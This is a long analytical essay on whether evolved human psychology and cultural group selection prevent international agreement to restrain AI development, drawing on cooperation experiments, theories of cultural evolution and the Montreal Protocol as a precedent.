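*Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024) makes this argument about the environment. (The Anthropocene is the period in which human activity has changed the whole planet.) It builds on the hypothesis that humans are partway through a major evolutionary transition, similar to the one that turned single cells into animals. In this transition, culture replaces genes as the main way of passing on useful information, and groups replace individuals as the units that compete. If the transition finished, after thousands or millions of years, it would produce "cultural superorganisms", societies as cooperative as an ant colony.

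The process works like a ratchet. A group finds a better way to hunt, farm or dig canals, and so feeds more people. The larger group is stronger and develops further techniques, which spread as the group expands. Each turn also takes more out of the environment. By the paper's estimate, human groups have grown about a hundred-million-fold. For most of that time, no group could affect the whole world much. Since the industrial revolution, a single large society has been able to affect all the others through its emissions or nuclear weapons.

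Waring and colleagues then put together four observations:

1. In the very long term, cultural change among groups drives human evolution, and it needs a population of groups to work on.
2. Looking after the whole planet takes global laws and technical systems, including some that enforce cooperation between groups.
3. Rules for managing a resource lag behind the growth of societies. They develop best inside a society that already covers the whole resource, which is why fines for pollution are stronger within nations than between them.
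4. Groups that compete in a shared environment evolve to take more from it.

They call this the population structure problem. Selection among groups could produce good management of a planet if there were many planets, each controlled by one society, so that the well-run ones could outlast the rest, but there is only one Earth, or as they put it, "we have only one patch".

Having only one planet deprives people of both competition and examples. In Nautilus' *Evolution Led Humans into a Trap* (2024), Waring focuses on the lack of examples. Modern irrigation, with its dams and gates, developed over a very long time as groups copied and improved one another's canals. People can't learn to protect their atmosphere in the same way, because Mars has no inhabitants whose mistakes they could study.

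The paper describes two possible futures. On path A, societies increasingly cooperate and build global governance from below. On path B, they compete more and more directly for the remaining resources, and the competition favours aggressive societies and destructive weapons. Path B could lead to ecological collapse fairly soon and even, in the very distant future, to extinction. Waring and colleagues think current trends favour path B, because cooperation within groups has usually grown through competition with other groups. They give the small-scale example of Maine lobster fishers, whose rival gangs seem to have become more cooperative internally by defending their waters against each other. But they acknowledge that there is not yet enough evidence to say how realistic path B is.

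### From carbon to AI

The fourth observation applies best to AI. A company that holds back a powerful model may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't, and a government may fear something similar. But selection works much faster on companies than on nations. Waring and colleagues count about 200 nations, which last about 250 years each, and 300 million companies, which last less than 20 on average. At those rates, the world replaces about 15 million companies a year but only one nation about every 15 months. Companies also have no territory to look after, so selection favours those that grow, regardless of the harm they do elsewhere.

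Competition could therefore eliminate cautious AI companies within a few years, but it can't eliminate cautious states nearly that fast. Even among companies, luck will matter a great deal because there are so few leading developers. If the United States and China race each other this decade, it will be because their leaders expect to lose by waiting, not because the countries that waited have already been eliminated. The first observation concerns the very long term, so it has almost no bearing on AI.

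The third applies to AI as a warning about delay. We expect national rules on AI to come before international ones and to be stricter. That lag would not prevent international rules, but a lag of decades matters more for a technology that changes every few months.

I would not expect the second to carry over in full.

Managing the biosphere means changing how people farm, fish, heat their homes and dispose of waste in every country. Restraint on AI would involve far fewer parties, although the number will rise if training powerful systems becomes cheaper.

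A country that burns coal suffers only a small part of the damage it does to the climate, but a developer that lost control of a superintelligent system would suffer along with everybody else. A developer that believes in the danger therefore has a selfish reason for restraint that a coal-burning country lacks. People can act to avoid such a disaster even though it has never happened, which natural selection cannot do.

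Humanity has only one planet and no others to learn from. That should worry people about AI, because if the worst happened, there might be no second attempt. But most parts of an agreement can be tested in individual countries. One country can license large training runs, another can send inspectors into data centres, and others can copy whatever works. Nobody can test in advance whether the whole arrangement would prevent a global catastrophe.

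### Rönn's Darwinian trap

The entrepreneur Kristian Rönn applies the argument directly to AI in his book *The Darwinian Trap*, which he has summarised in three online essays. In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, he argues that natural selection is the root of the world's failure to coordinate. It works on anything that varies, survives at different rates and passes on its features, so it shapes companies and countries as well as mice. He uses "Darwinian demons" to mean selection pressures that reward short-sighted behaviour and do widespread harm over time. On the Grand Banks off Newfoundland, for example, cod fishers who kept to a quota would have lost out to those who overfished, and the stock eventually collapsed.

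Arms races are his main concern. Weapons have progressed from the stone axe, which kills one person at a time, to nuclear bombs that could kill billions. At some point, he writes, a state "cannot simply choose to opt out". He sees the United States and China repeating the pattern in a race to superintelligence. He thinks AI is worse than earlier weapons because human intelligence has so far limited how deadly a technology people could invent, and AI may remove that limit.

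Rönn conflates two explanations. The first is that selection gave people a taste for short-term and local gains. The second is that companies and states that hold back lose to competitors, whatever their leaders are like. Only the first concerns evolved psychology, and most of his examples illustrate the second. Perfectly patient and impartial cod fishers would still have gone out of business if they had kept to their quotas while others didn't. He lists "race to the bottom" and "tragedy of the commons" as other names for his demons, and says he wants people to stop blaming individuals and look at the system they are in. This is a good argument for changing the incentives, but it gives little support to the fatalist claim.

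In his second essay, *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, he considers a more hopeful reading of evolution. He lists the times when cooperation overcame selfishness, such as when membranes sheltered long RNA molecules from shorter ones that copied themselves faster, and when immune defences held back cancer in animals. The last entry in his table is nations, where he puts a question mark. He warns against assuming that cooperation always wins, since only the winners are around to draw that conclusion. If ten billion sealed rooms each had a one in six chance of dying out in every generation, about one would be left after 126 generations (10 billion × (5/6)¹²⁶ is roughly 1), and its inhabitants would think life was very safe.

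This is a fair point about the survival of life on Earth, but it applies less to the historical record of agreements between states. That record could be misleading only about failures that leave no survivors. When the League of Nations failed, many people survived and could study why.

### What Rönn would do about it

Rönn starts from five ways cooperation can evolve, identified by the biologist Martin Nowak. He sets aside kinship, repeated dealings between pairs, and tight local networks as too narrow. That leaves reputation and selection between groups, which for humanity he takes to mean a dominant power that punishes defectors. He puts most of his hope in reputation because a world government might become a tyranny.

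Rönn proposes a "reputational market", in which people bet on how much good or harm a company will do and their predictions are combined into a score. A company that did business with a low scorer would lower its own score. Suppose bettors expect an AI company to enable a terrorist attack. TSMC, which makes advanced chips, might stop supplying it for fear of losing access to the machines TSMC buys from ASML. ASML in turn would worry about the pension funds that invest in it. Pension funds manage $51 trillion in OECD countries. Rönn also wants locks built into chips to stop anyone from training large uncertified models, and he thinks that American and Chinese dependence on each other's supplies could eventually lead to a joint AI consortium.

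The scheme is attractive because it uses competition instead of trying to suppress it. But a pension fund has little influence over a government that wants AI for its army and can pay for its own suppliers. The scores might not mean much either. Rönn himself reports that rival agencies' ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct have an average correlation of only 54 per cent, compared with 94 to 96 per cent for credit ratings. He expects his markets to do better because they would reward accurate predictions, but he cites no trial of one. He says they aren't a complete solution and supports regulation as well. He also has a commercial interest in this area as a co-founder of Lucid Computing, which develops technology for tracking export-controlled AI chips, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

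Rönn too quickly dismisses repeated dealing as a basis for cooperation. Such cooperation breaks down in large groups, but an agreement on AI could begin with two governments, and the United States and China can expect to deal with each other for a long time. The main threat to it is the belief that superintelligence would bring permanent victory, because a winner who never had to deal with the loser again would not have to fear retaliation.

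### Rules that people choose

In the single group of 200 from the opening example, non-cooperators leave 1.5 successors each and cooperators leave 1.4, so the share of cooperators falls from 50 to 48 per cent. If the group adopts a penalty that reduces each non-cooperator's successors by 0.2, and enforcing it reduces each cooperator's by 0.05, the figures become 1.3 and 1.35. The share of cooperators then rises from 50 to 51 per cent, even without a second group. Humanity has no rival planet, so competition between groups can't produce such a penalty for everyone, but people can also decide to adopt one.

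*Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (Richerson, Boyd and Efferson, 2024) develops this reply, which carries some weight because Boyd and Richerson did much to establish the theory of cultural group selection. The paper distinguishes blind forces in cultural evolution, such as chance and natural selection, from "agentic" ones, in which people invent, choose, teach and persuade. War is partly a blind force, since leaders choose to fight but cannot choose who wins. After the world wars, politicians set up the League of Nations and then the United Nations to avoid leaving matters to selection by war, with "some, but far from complete, success".

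They agree that competition between planets is science fiction, and that "we are presumably on our own". They instead offer a simple model of how rules can change without any group dying out or being conquered. Somebody proposes a new rule and tries to recruit supporters, while others defend the old one, whose advantages and drawbacks people know better. The new rule wins when its supporters hold the balance of power, so opinion can shift gradually for years before the law suddenly changes, as happened with gay marriage.

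The model fits a country better than the world, because the world has no legislature and a few powerful states can block almost anything. Deliberate choices can also be unwise. Richerson and colleagues point out that people use their agency for narrow or short-term ends too. In their view, the fossil fuel industry's political power has blocked all but incremental action on climate change. AI companies act just as deliberately as fossil fuel companies.

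Waring and colleagues concede much of this. They call their theory new and untested. They note that existing models of how groups come to manage resources leave out foresight, so people may do better than the models predict. They list existing global agreements, among them the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and say that solving climate change would take far less cooperation than a superorganism would. They also propose using competition to encourage cooperation, for example through climate clubs and carbon tariffs, which can make it costly to stay outside an agreement. A club of states that shared advanced chips only with countries that accepted inspection would apply the same idea to AI.

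Their colleagues have not settled the matter. Søgaard Jørgensen, Weinberger and Waring (2024), in *Evolution and sustainability*, call the "one planet problem" important and controversial, and ask researchers to formally model and test the optimistic and pessimistic theories. They also report the more hopeful view of Erle Ellis, who argues that many past societies transformed themselves to survive unprecedented environmental problems and that present societies are even more capable of doing so. Ellis's view is encouraging about adaptation, but a society can adapt well without cooperating with its rivals.

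So the population structure problem is a good reason not to expect cooperation to keep widening by itself until it includes everyone. People would have to extend it to all groups deliberately, while competition between groups worked against them. This makes a global agreement on AI less likely than the long upward trend in cooperation might suggest, but it does not show that one is impossible.

### Can a shared danger stand in for a rival?

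If outside enemies unite groups, perhaps a common danger could unite humanity. In *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, Barclay and Benard (2020) compared the two kinds of threat in an experiment with 120 people at a Canadian university, who played 20 rounds in groups of three. In each round, players received 50 or 80 "lab dollars" and decided how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the three. Each dollar a player contributed returned 50 cents to that player. But the group also risked failing, and if it did, all its members lost their earnings from that round and the one before. Each dollar in the fund reduced this risk by half a percentage point.

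Half the groups read that failure meant losing out to rival firms, and the other half read that it meant going bankrupt in an uncertain economy. The rules were identical, and no rival firm existed in either version. Players who read about rivals gave about 7 percentage points more of their money. Players in both versions also gave more as the apparent risk rose, and on average a 30-point increase in risk had about the same effect as mentioning a rival. The gap between the versions seemed to close when the risk was very high, though the evidence for that is weaker. An earlier experiment by Jordan and colleagues, in which players had to reach a fixed target, found no difference between the two kinds of threat.

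A common danger can thus produce much of the increase in cooperation that a rival does, at least among students playing for small sums, and perhaps all of it if people think the danger is grave enough. But people disagree about how grave the danger from AI is. The players were shown a figure for their risk, while nobody can give governments an agreed figure for the risk from superintelligence. Players in the bankruptcy version also gave about 7 points more after a round in which their group had failed. Governments might likewise cooperate more after smaller AI accidents, but the largest kind might leave them no chance to try again.

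Cooperation may also depend on who would be harmed. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues describe a mathematical model by Safarzyńska and Smaldino in which a worldwide harm encourages cooperation within local groups if it falls mainly on the rich, and undermines it if it falls mainly on the poor. Losing control of a superintelligent system would threaten the owners of AI companies as well as everyone else, but job losses from AI would not threaten those owners in the same way.

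Neither experiment tested the situation that governments face over AI, in which two rivals share a danger and each could use the other to rally its own side. But Barclay and Benard did let players pay to make the risk look higher or lower to the rest of their group, and on average players made it look higher. Those with the larger allowance, who stood for leaders, spent slightly more on this than others when the threat was a rival, but not when it was the economy. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Who Cries Wolf, and When*, suggests that members can exploit their group by exaggerating a threat, because groups cooperate more when threatened. A politician or an AI executive who wants support at home may therefore gain more by warning about a foreign competitor than about a danger that both countries share.

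## Which psychological obstacles do experiments find?

People who think human nature rules out restraint on AI usually argue that people favour their own nation, want benefits now, do too little about uncertain dangers, and can't take in how bad the worst outcomes would be. Psychologists and economists have found some version of each of these biases, mostly using surveys and games played for small sums, like the one Barclay and Benard used. The size of a bias matters more than its existence, because even a universal bias can be too weak to decide whether people cooperate.

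### Favouring one's own nation

Parochial cooperation means cooperating more readily with members of one's own group than with outsiders. Romano, Sutter and colleagues looked for it among 18,411 people in nations that together hold about 73 per cent of the world's population (*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, 2021).

The experimenters used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. Each player started with 10 units of money and chose how many to give to a partner, who faced the same choice. The partner received double the amount given, so two players who gave everything ended with 20 units each, while two who kept everything ended with 10 each. But giving units away earned a player nothing, so each player always ended with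 more by keeping everything. Each person made 12 of these decisions, with partners from their own nation, from another nation, or of unstated nationality.

People gave more to compatriots than to others in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. It averaged 0.22 standard deviations, which is small. At that average, a randomly chosen gift to a compatriot would be larger than a randomly chosen gift to somebody else about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no bias. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations in the United States and 0.38 in China. Across all decisions, players gave away about 41 per cent of their units, although a purely selfish player would have given none.

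The bias also looks reliable. An earlier analysis of 212 experiments found a bias of about the same size. Most of Romano's players made choices about imaginary money, but in Brazil, India and Poland the researchers paid some of them real money, and the bias did not change. The players may have guessed what the experiment was about, since they saw one nationality after another. Romano and colleagues reply that real money should have weakened any wish to please the experimenters.

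The bias hardly varied between nations, and neither the rule of law, effective government nor religion predicted how strong it was. Fatalists could find more support in this result, since it suggests that better institutions at home may not make people less partial to their compatriots. It doesn't prove the bias is innate, because all 42 nations also have borders, flags and schools that teach national history, which could also explain it. Studies of less industrialised societies have found much more variation in how far people favour their own group, though they used different games.

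The players seemed to favour compatriots rather than be hostile to foreigners. This would be good news for an agreement between rivals, but the game is a poor test of hostility because players could only give or keep money and had no chance to pay to hurt a foreigner.

### Does contact with the wider world help?

Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2018), in *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation*, describe an experiment with adults in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. Each person divided ten tokens, worth 50 cents apiece in local purchasing power, between three envelopes:

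- A token in the "Personal" envelope stayed with its owner.
- The experimenters doubled a token in the "Local" envelope and shared it among four people from the same area, so the owner got half a token back.
- They tripled a token in the "World" envelope and shared it among twelve people, eight of them from two other countries, so the owner got back a quarter.

Each person finished with 10 tokens if everyone chose Personal, 20 if everyone chose Local, and 30 if everyone chose World. World was therefore the best choice for the twelve as a group, but it was the worst choice for any one person's own earnings.

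Buchan and her co-workers reported in 2009 that people with more connections abroad put more into the World envelope, and that average contributions were higher in more globalised countries. The later analysis suggests a reason. Well-connected people identified more with the world as a whole, and people who did so cooperated more with distant strangers without giving less to their neighbours. *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023) likewise found that people who identified with humanity also tended to support local and national goals.

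These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way if open-minded people seek out foreign contacts. On average, people also felt less attached to the world than to their country or local area. Still, the results count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of loyalty, so that being more loyal to humanity must make them less loyal to their nation.

*Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (2025) tests the effect of payoffs more directly, in an online experiment with 1,401 people. The option to cooperate locally reduced global cooperation, but larger rewards for global cooperation restored it. People may well prefer to help those close to them, but how much they act on that preference depends on the rewards for each choice.

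### Wanting it now

Present bias is an extra preference for whatever comes immediately. It is a simple form of the discounting that Ivliev blames for the AI race. Suppose someone values anything that isn't immediate at 80 per cent of its worth. They would take $100 today over $110 next week, because the $110 is worth only $88 to them now. But they would choose $110 in a year and a week over $100 in a year, because both amounts are reduced by the same 20 per cent. After a year has passed, the $100 is available immediately, so they will switch to it if they can.

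Laboratory studies find present bias in many people, though not everyone, and more consistently when people decide when to do tedious work than when to receive money. Money is a poor test because someone may choose $100 today over a larger sum next week simply out of doubt that the experimenter will pay later.

Present bias makes it harder to keep a promise of restraint than to make one. A government might sincerely agree to a limit that starts in two years and then want to postpone it when the date arrives. But the bias also makes future limits easier to agree on than immediate ones, and people who know they have it can bind themselves in advance, as savers do when they put money into accounts that penalise early withdrawals.

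Protecting later generations is a different problem, because even a perfectly patient person gets nothing back for the sacrifice. Hauser, Rand, Peysakhovich and Nowak studied this problem with a game in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). According to the Harvard Gazette (2014), groups of five online players had 100 units to divide. The next group inherited a full pool if the players left enough, and nothing if they took too much.

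When each player decided alone, groups nearly always used up the resource. When they voted on how much to take, they consistently preserved it. A simplified example shows why. Five players share a pool that refills for later players only if the five take no more than 50 units in total. If four take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60, so one greedy player has ruined the pool for everyone who comes later. If the five instead vote for those same amounts and everyone takes the median, 10, the total is 50 and the pool refills.

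Voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did. But the vote had to be "binding for all involved", according to the summary reprinted in Bownds's blog post *Cooperating with the future* (2014). In the simplified version, if the vote binds only three players and the other two take 20 each, the five players take 70 in total and the pool is lost. An agreement on AI that left out one or two leading developers could fail in the same way.

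Other researchers have since confirmed that people often fail later generations when nothing restrains them. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) had players contribute to a shared pool rather than limit what they took from it. Groups seldom reached the target without punishment, and letting players punish others in the same generation was only partly successful. Voting may therefore work better than punishment, although the two games differ in other ways. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave players a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the pool themselves. These players cooperated more, except when they also heard a recording of people chatting, perhaps because it made the group seem larger.

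Chang's version is closer to the situation with AI. If the worst dangers are years rather than generations away, the people who decide on restraint will live with the results. They may still be impatient, but they don't need to care much about people not yet born.

### A round of the climate game

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and his co-workers designed a game about dangerous climate change, the collective-risk dilemma, which researchers have used ever since. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Six players get €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account holds €120 at the end, players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, they risk losing everything. They know the probability of that loss from the start, and it was 90,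 50 or 10 per cent in different versions.

An even split would be €2 per player each round, or €12 in total. Suppose four players give €2 in the first round and two give nothing. The account then holds €8, four players have €38 left, two still have €40, and everyone can see who gave what. The group must now average about €12.44 a round over the remaining nine rounds.

If every round goes like the first, the account ends at €80 and the group fails. With a 90 per cent risk, each giver then has a one in ten chance of keeping €20, and each free rider has a one in ten chance of keeping €40. If two of the givers pay €4 every round to make up the shortfall, the group succeeds, but those two finish with nothing while the free riders each keep €40. Waiting to see whether others will pay can also make the group fail. Six players can add at most €24 in a round, so a group that enters the last round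 with less than €96 can no longer succeed.

The size of the risk determines whether paying makes sense. A player who pays a fair share in a successful group keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 at a 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. So only the highest risk gives a group of selfish players a clear reason to reach the target. Even at that risk, only about half of Milinski's groups reached it, and this became the game's best-known result.

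That finding has not held up well. Vicens and colleagues ran the 90 per cent version with 320 visitors to a fair in Barcelona, aged 11 to 73, and every group reached the target. They also paid in early, whereas the original groups fell behind and tried to catch up. In about half of the games, players started with unequal amounts, from €20 to €60. The poorest players in these games gave about 71 per cent of their money and the richest about 47 per cent. In *Cooperative climate action under background risk* (2025), groups without any added complication contributed an average of 121.88 tokens, just over the 120 they needed.

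Nobody knows exactly why the later groups did better. The Barcelona players knew that a successful group's money would go towards planting trees nearby, while the money in Milinski's experiment would have paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. The Barcelona players may also have thought more about climate change than students did in 2008. But groups playing by nearly the same rules failed half the time in one place and never in the other, so human nature can't have determined the result.

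### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few, everyone in it lost a larger sum. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

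Some groups knew that each player would lose €15 unless the group bought 150 chips. Others also knew they needed 150 chips, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. Across these two conditions, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. In another 20 groups, the players knew only that the number of chips needed was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. All 20 lost money. On average, they proposed a target of about 167 chips, pledged nearly as many and bought fewer than 80.

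The payoffs explain most of this. When the threshold is 150 and everybody else buys 15 chips, a player who buys one fewer expensive chip than that saves €1 but triggers a loss of €15. Nobody wants to do that, so each player can trust the rest. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do and defecting if they don't.

When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, and every chip also pays each player €0.05. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, because a selfish player won't pay €1 for a chip that returns them €0.20, even though it is worth €2 to the ten players together.

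The same calculation shows how precisely players must know the threshold. If the range of possible thresholds is W chips wide, an extra chip within it is worth 15/W + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds the €1 price only when W is below about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* describes a later experiment in which success dropped near that width. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports that 80 per cent of groups in that experiment avoided disaster when they knew the threshold, 40 per cent did when it lay within a range of 10 chips, and none did when the range was 20 chips or more.

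Hurlstone and his co-workers repeated the test over ten rounds with 240 people at an Australian university, in groups of six. When groups knew the threshold was $120, 90 per cent of them collected at least that much. Only 30 per cent did so when the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240. When the researchers narrowed the range to between $108 and $132 halfway through, 70 per cent did. With ten groups in each condition, that improvement could be due to chance, though the increase in what people paid was clearer. A warning that narrowed the range only to between $84 and $156 had little effect.

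So the effect of an uncertain threshold has replicated, and it is much larger than the effect of nationality. But uncertainty doesn't mainly expose a psychological weakness. Perfectly rational, selfish players would have done worse, so evolved psychology made the real players more cooperative than their incentives alone would have. In the first experiment, selfish players would have bought no chips, while the students bought nearly 80 per group. In the Australian experiment, when the threshold was most uncertain, selfish players would have paid about $11 per group, while the real players paid $101.

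AI has the same problem in a severe form, because nobody knows what level of capability would put a system beyond human control, or whether a single such level exists. The results suggest that disagreement about where the danger begins could hinder coordination more than disagreement about how bad it would be. They are less informative about people who doubt there is any danger, because every player knew that the group would lose money if it fell short.

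Barrett and Dannenberg don't expect scientists to find the climate's thresholds precisely enough. They recommend changing the payoffs instead, for example by restricting trade with countries outside a treaty, so that the loss depends on a rule rather than on nature. Waring and colleagues propose something similar with their climate clubs. If states enforced a maximum size for AI training runs in this way, everybody would know the limit, even if it was set too high or too low.

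### How bad would extinction be?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because extinction also destroys the whole human future, but he expected most people to disagree. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested his prediction by asking people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and one that kills 80 per cent of humanity, or between 80 per cent and 100 per cent.

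Most people answered as Parfit had predicted. The researchers then changed the description to find out why, and repeated the study with Americans and with students at Oxford. The table gives the share who thought the last 20 per cent made the greater difference.

| What people read | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain description | 23% | 19% | 37% |
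| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| The victims become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Survivors go on to a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

People seem to focus on the immediate deaths, and fewer do so when the victims are animals or when people are made sterile rather than killed. The sterility result was not statistically significant among the Americans, but the other results held in both countries. A short reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit. Telling people that the future would be wonderful had an even larger effect, though the question then suggests much of the answer.

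The majority may not be mistaken. Someone who thinks the harm of a catastrophe lies in the deaths it causes can consistently hold that losing the first 80 per cent of people matters more than losing the last 20. The disagreement may also hardly matter for AI, because a person who would do a great deal to prevent six billion deaths already has enough reason to support restraint.

Scope neglect, in which people's concern fails to grow in proportion to the number of victims, is a more serious problem. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. The median answer was 20 per cent. Among other participants, who first answered the same question about a city of a million people, the median for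 all of humanity was 9.5 per cent. The comparison seems to have reminded them how much larger a disaster extinction would be.

However, their priorities did not change. Both groups gave nearly the same answers when asked to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and problems like healthcare and homelessness. In another experiment, the researchers spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. This had no effect on priorities either, and it lowered people's median estimate of the risk from 12 to 5 per cent.

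The researchers suggest that such priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the present problem) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), people given no special instruction averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, two months later. The experiments differed in their samples and in the questions asked earlier, and one of these differences apparently moved people's answers much further than the lessons did. Similarly, 63 per cent of Americans in a smaller survey agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, but another sample ranked it sixth out of eight issues, behind law and order and ahead of transport.

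Coleman and colleagues also surveyed 143 people in China, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 15 per cent. The median among 185 Americans was 5 per cent, a difference that could be chance. Both groups regarded extinction as a real possibility, so the two countries that matter most for an agreement on AI don't seem to differ much on this point. But the samples were small and recruited online, and the questions mentioned AI, if at all, only as one example alongside risks like nuclear war and engineered pandemics. People who have used AI every day may judge its risks quite differently from those of an asteroid.

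Ignorance of the danger, then, doesn't explain why people give it a low priority, and neither does despair. Of the Americans, 92 per cent thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk, and people rated governments as the most able to act. They thought that about 2 per cent of the world's income was spent on the problem and that 11 per cent should be. These answers fit poorly with Brooks's account, in which evolved minds can't see the danger.

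### Anger, disgust and stigma

Evolved psychology may also help restrain AI development. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that a moral backlash could slow AI. People can come to find a practice disgusting and shun those who take part in it. If many people felt that way about building superintelligence, companies might struggle to hire and raise money even if it were legal. Stigma can also spread faster than legislation because nobody has to negotiate it.

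No experiment has tested whether stigma can slow a technology, but several have tested parts of the mechanism. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), groups of about 39 people contributed to a common good. After each round, everyone played a prisoner's dilemma with two neighbours. People cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little, and low contributors gave more to the common good after both neighbours had refused to cooperate with them. Pressure from a few neighbours thus influenced behaviour towards the whole group, which is how Miller's backlash would have to work.

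Anger can also help groups cooperate. In *Emotion expression and cooperation under collective risks* (2023), players of a collective-risk game invested more and were more likely to reach the target when the emotion expressed around them was often anger than when it was often joy. The effect appeared in two separate samples. The researchers designed the emotional patterns, so they measured how people respond to anger, not how often it would arise. They think players took the anger as a sign that the group expected more of them.

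Talk alone may not sway committed free riders, the people who matter most. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that groups did better when members could share their feelings and expectations, even if they came from different cultures. The improvement came from cooperative players, who kept contributing despite a shortfall, while committed free riders ignored what others shared. Hauser's low contributors did respond, but their neighbours had taken money from them as well as shown disapproval.

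This points to the main weakness in Miller's argument. A company that cares little about its reputation, or a secret military laboratory, would escape most of the pressure, and the most scrupulous people would probably leave the industry first. A country's rivals could also see a backlash there as an opportunity. And disgust is a poor guide to danger, so people might turn against AI-generated pictures but ignore a risky training run. Stigma would probably work best in support of an agreement, where it could make cheating shameful in countries that had already promised to hold back.

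### From players to governments

All these experiments used small stakes. Romano's ten units were worth 25 minutes' pay, and the most that anyone could lose in Magdeburg was €20. Using real instead of imaginary money made no difference to Romano's results, but the sums were small in both cases. Nobody can run a game in which the players stand to lose a company or a war. Many of the players were also students, and the Barcelona results suggest that student samples may understate cooperation, since the general public cooperated more.

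Predicting a state's policy from individual people's biases is even harder. Politicians who compete for votes by standing up to foreigners could turn a slight preference for compatriots into a hostile policy. Professional negotiators who have dealt with each other for years might show less of that preference than the average citizen. We can't tell from experiments on individuals whether small biases will grow or disappear within a government.

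The comparisons within each experiment are more informative than the averages. Barrett and Dannenberg assigned their students to the different games at random, so the groups had much the same psychology. Eighteen of 20 groups avoided disaster under one set of conditions, and none of 20 did under the other. Hauser's players saved or exhausted their pool depending on whether they voted. Changing the rules could not have made so much difference if evolution had set a limit on cooperation that no rule could move, as the strong reading of the fatalist's second premise requires.

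But an experimenter set those rules, counted the votes, announced the threshold and took the money from groups that failed, and no player could refuse to go along. States that want to restrain a technology have to write the rules themselves, persuade their rivals to accept them and catch anyone who cheats.

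## Have states held back powerful technologies before?

States have sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology and kept their word. Each such case is evidence against the claim that evolved human psychology rules out global coordination on AI, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard it was to cooperate under the conditions at the time. Other attempts have failed, and those count too.

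### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which screens out the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning badly every spring. Two years later, two dozen countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required rich countries to phase them out completely by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty, and countries have stopped making about 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers.

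The Montreal Protocol spread so widely partly because members had to stop buying CFCs, and later some of the goods containing them, from countries that stayed outside. Suppose a refrigerator maker saves a little on each machine by using CFCs but cannot sell to members. The lost sales matter little if members make up a tenth of the world market, but would ruin the company if they make up nine tenths. So each country that joined gave the rest a stronger reason to follow.

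The Montreal Protocol also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid their costs of switching from CFCs. China and India, which expected to build refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people, joined after the fund was set up. Substitutes mattered too. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, backed international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements.

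Scientists caught cheating on one banned gas, CFC-11. In 2018 they reported that its emissions had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

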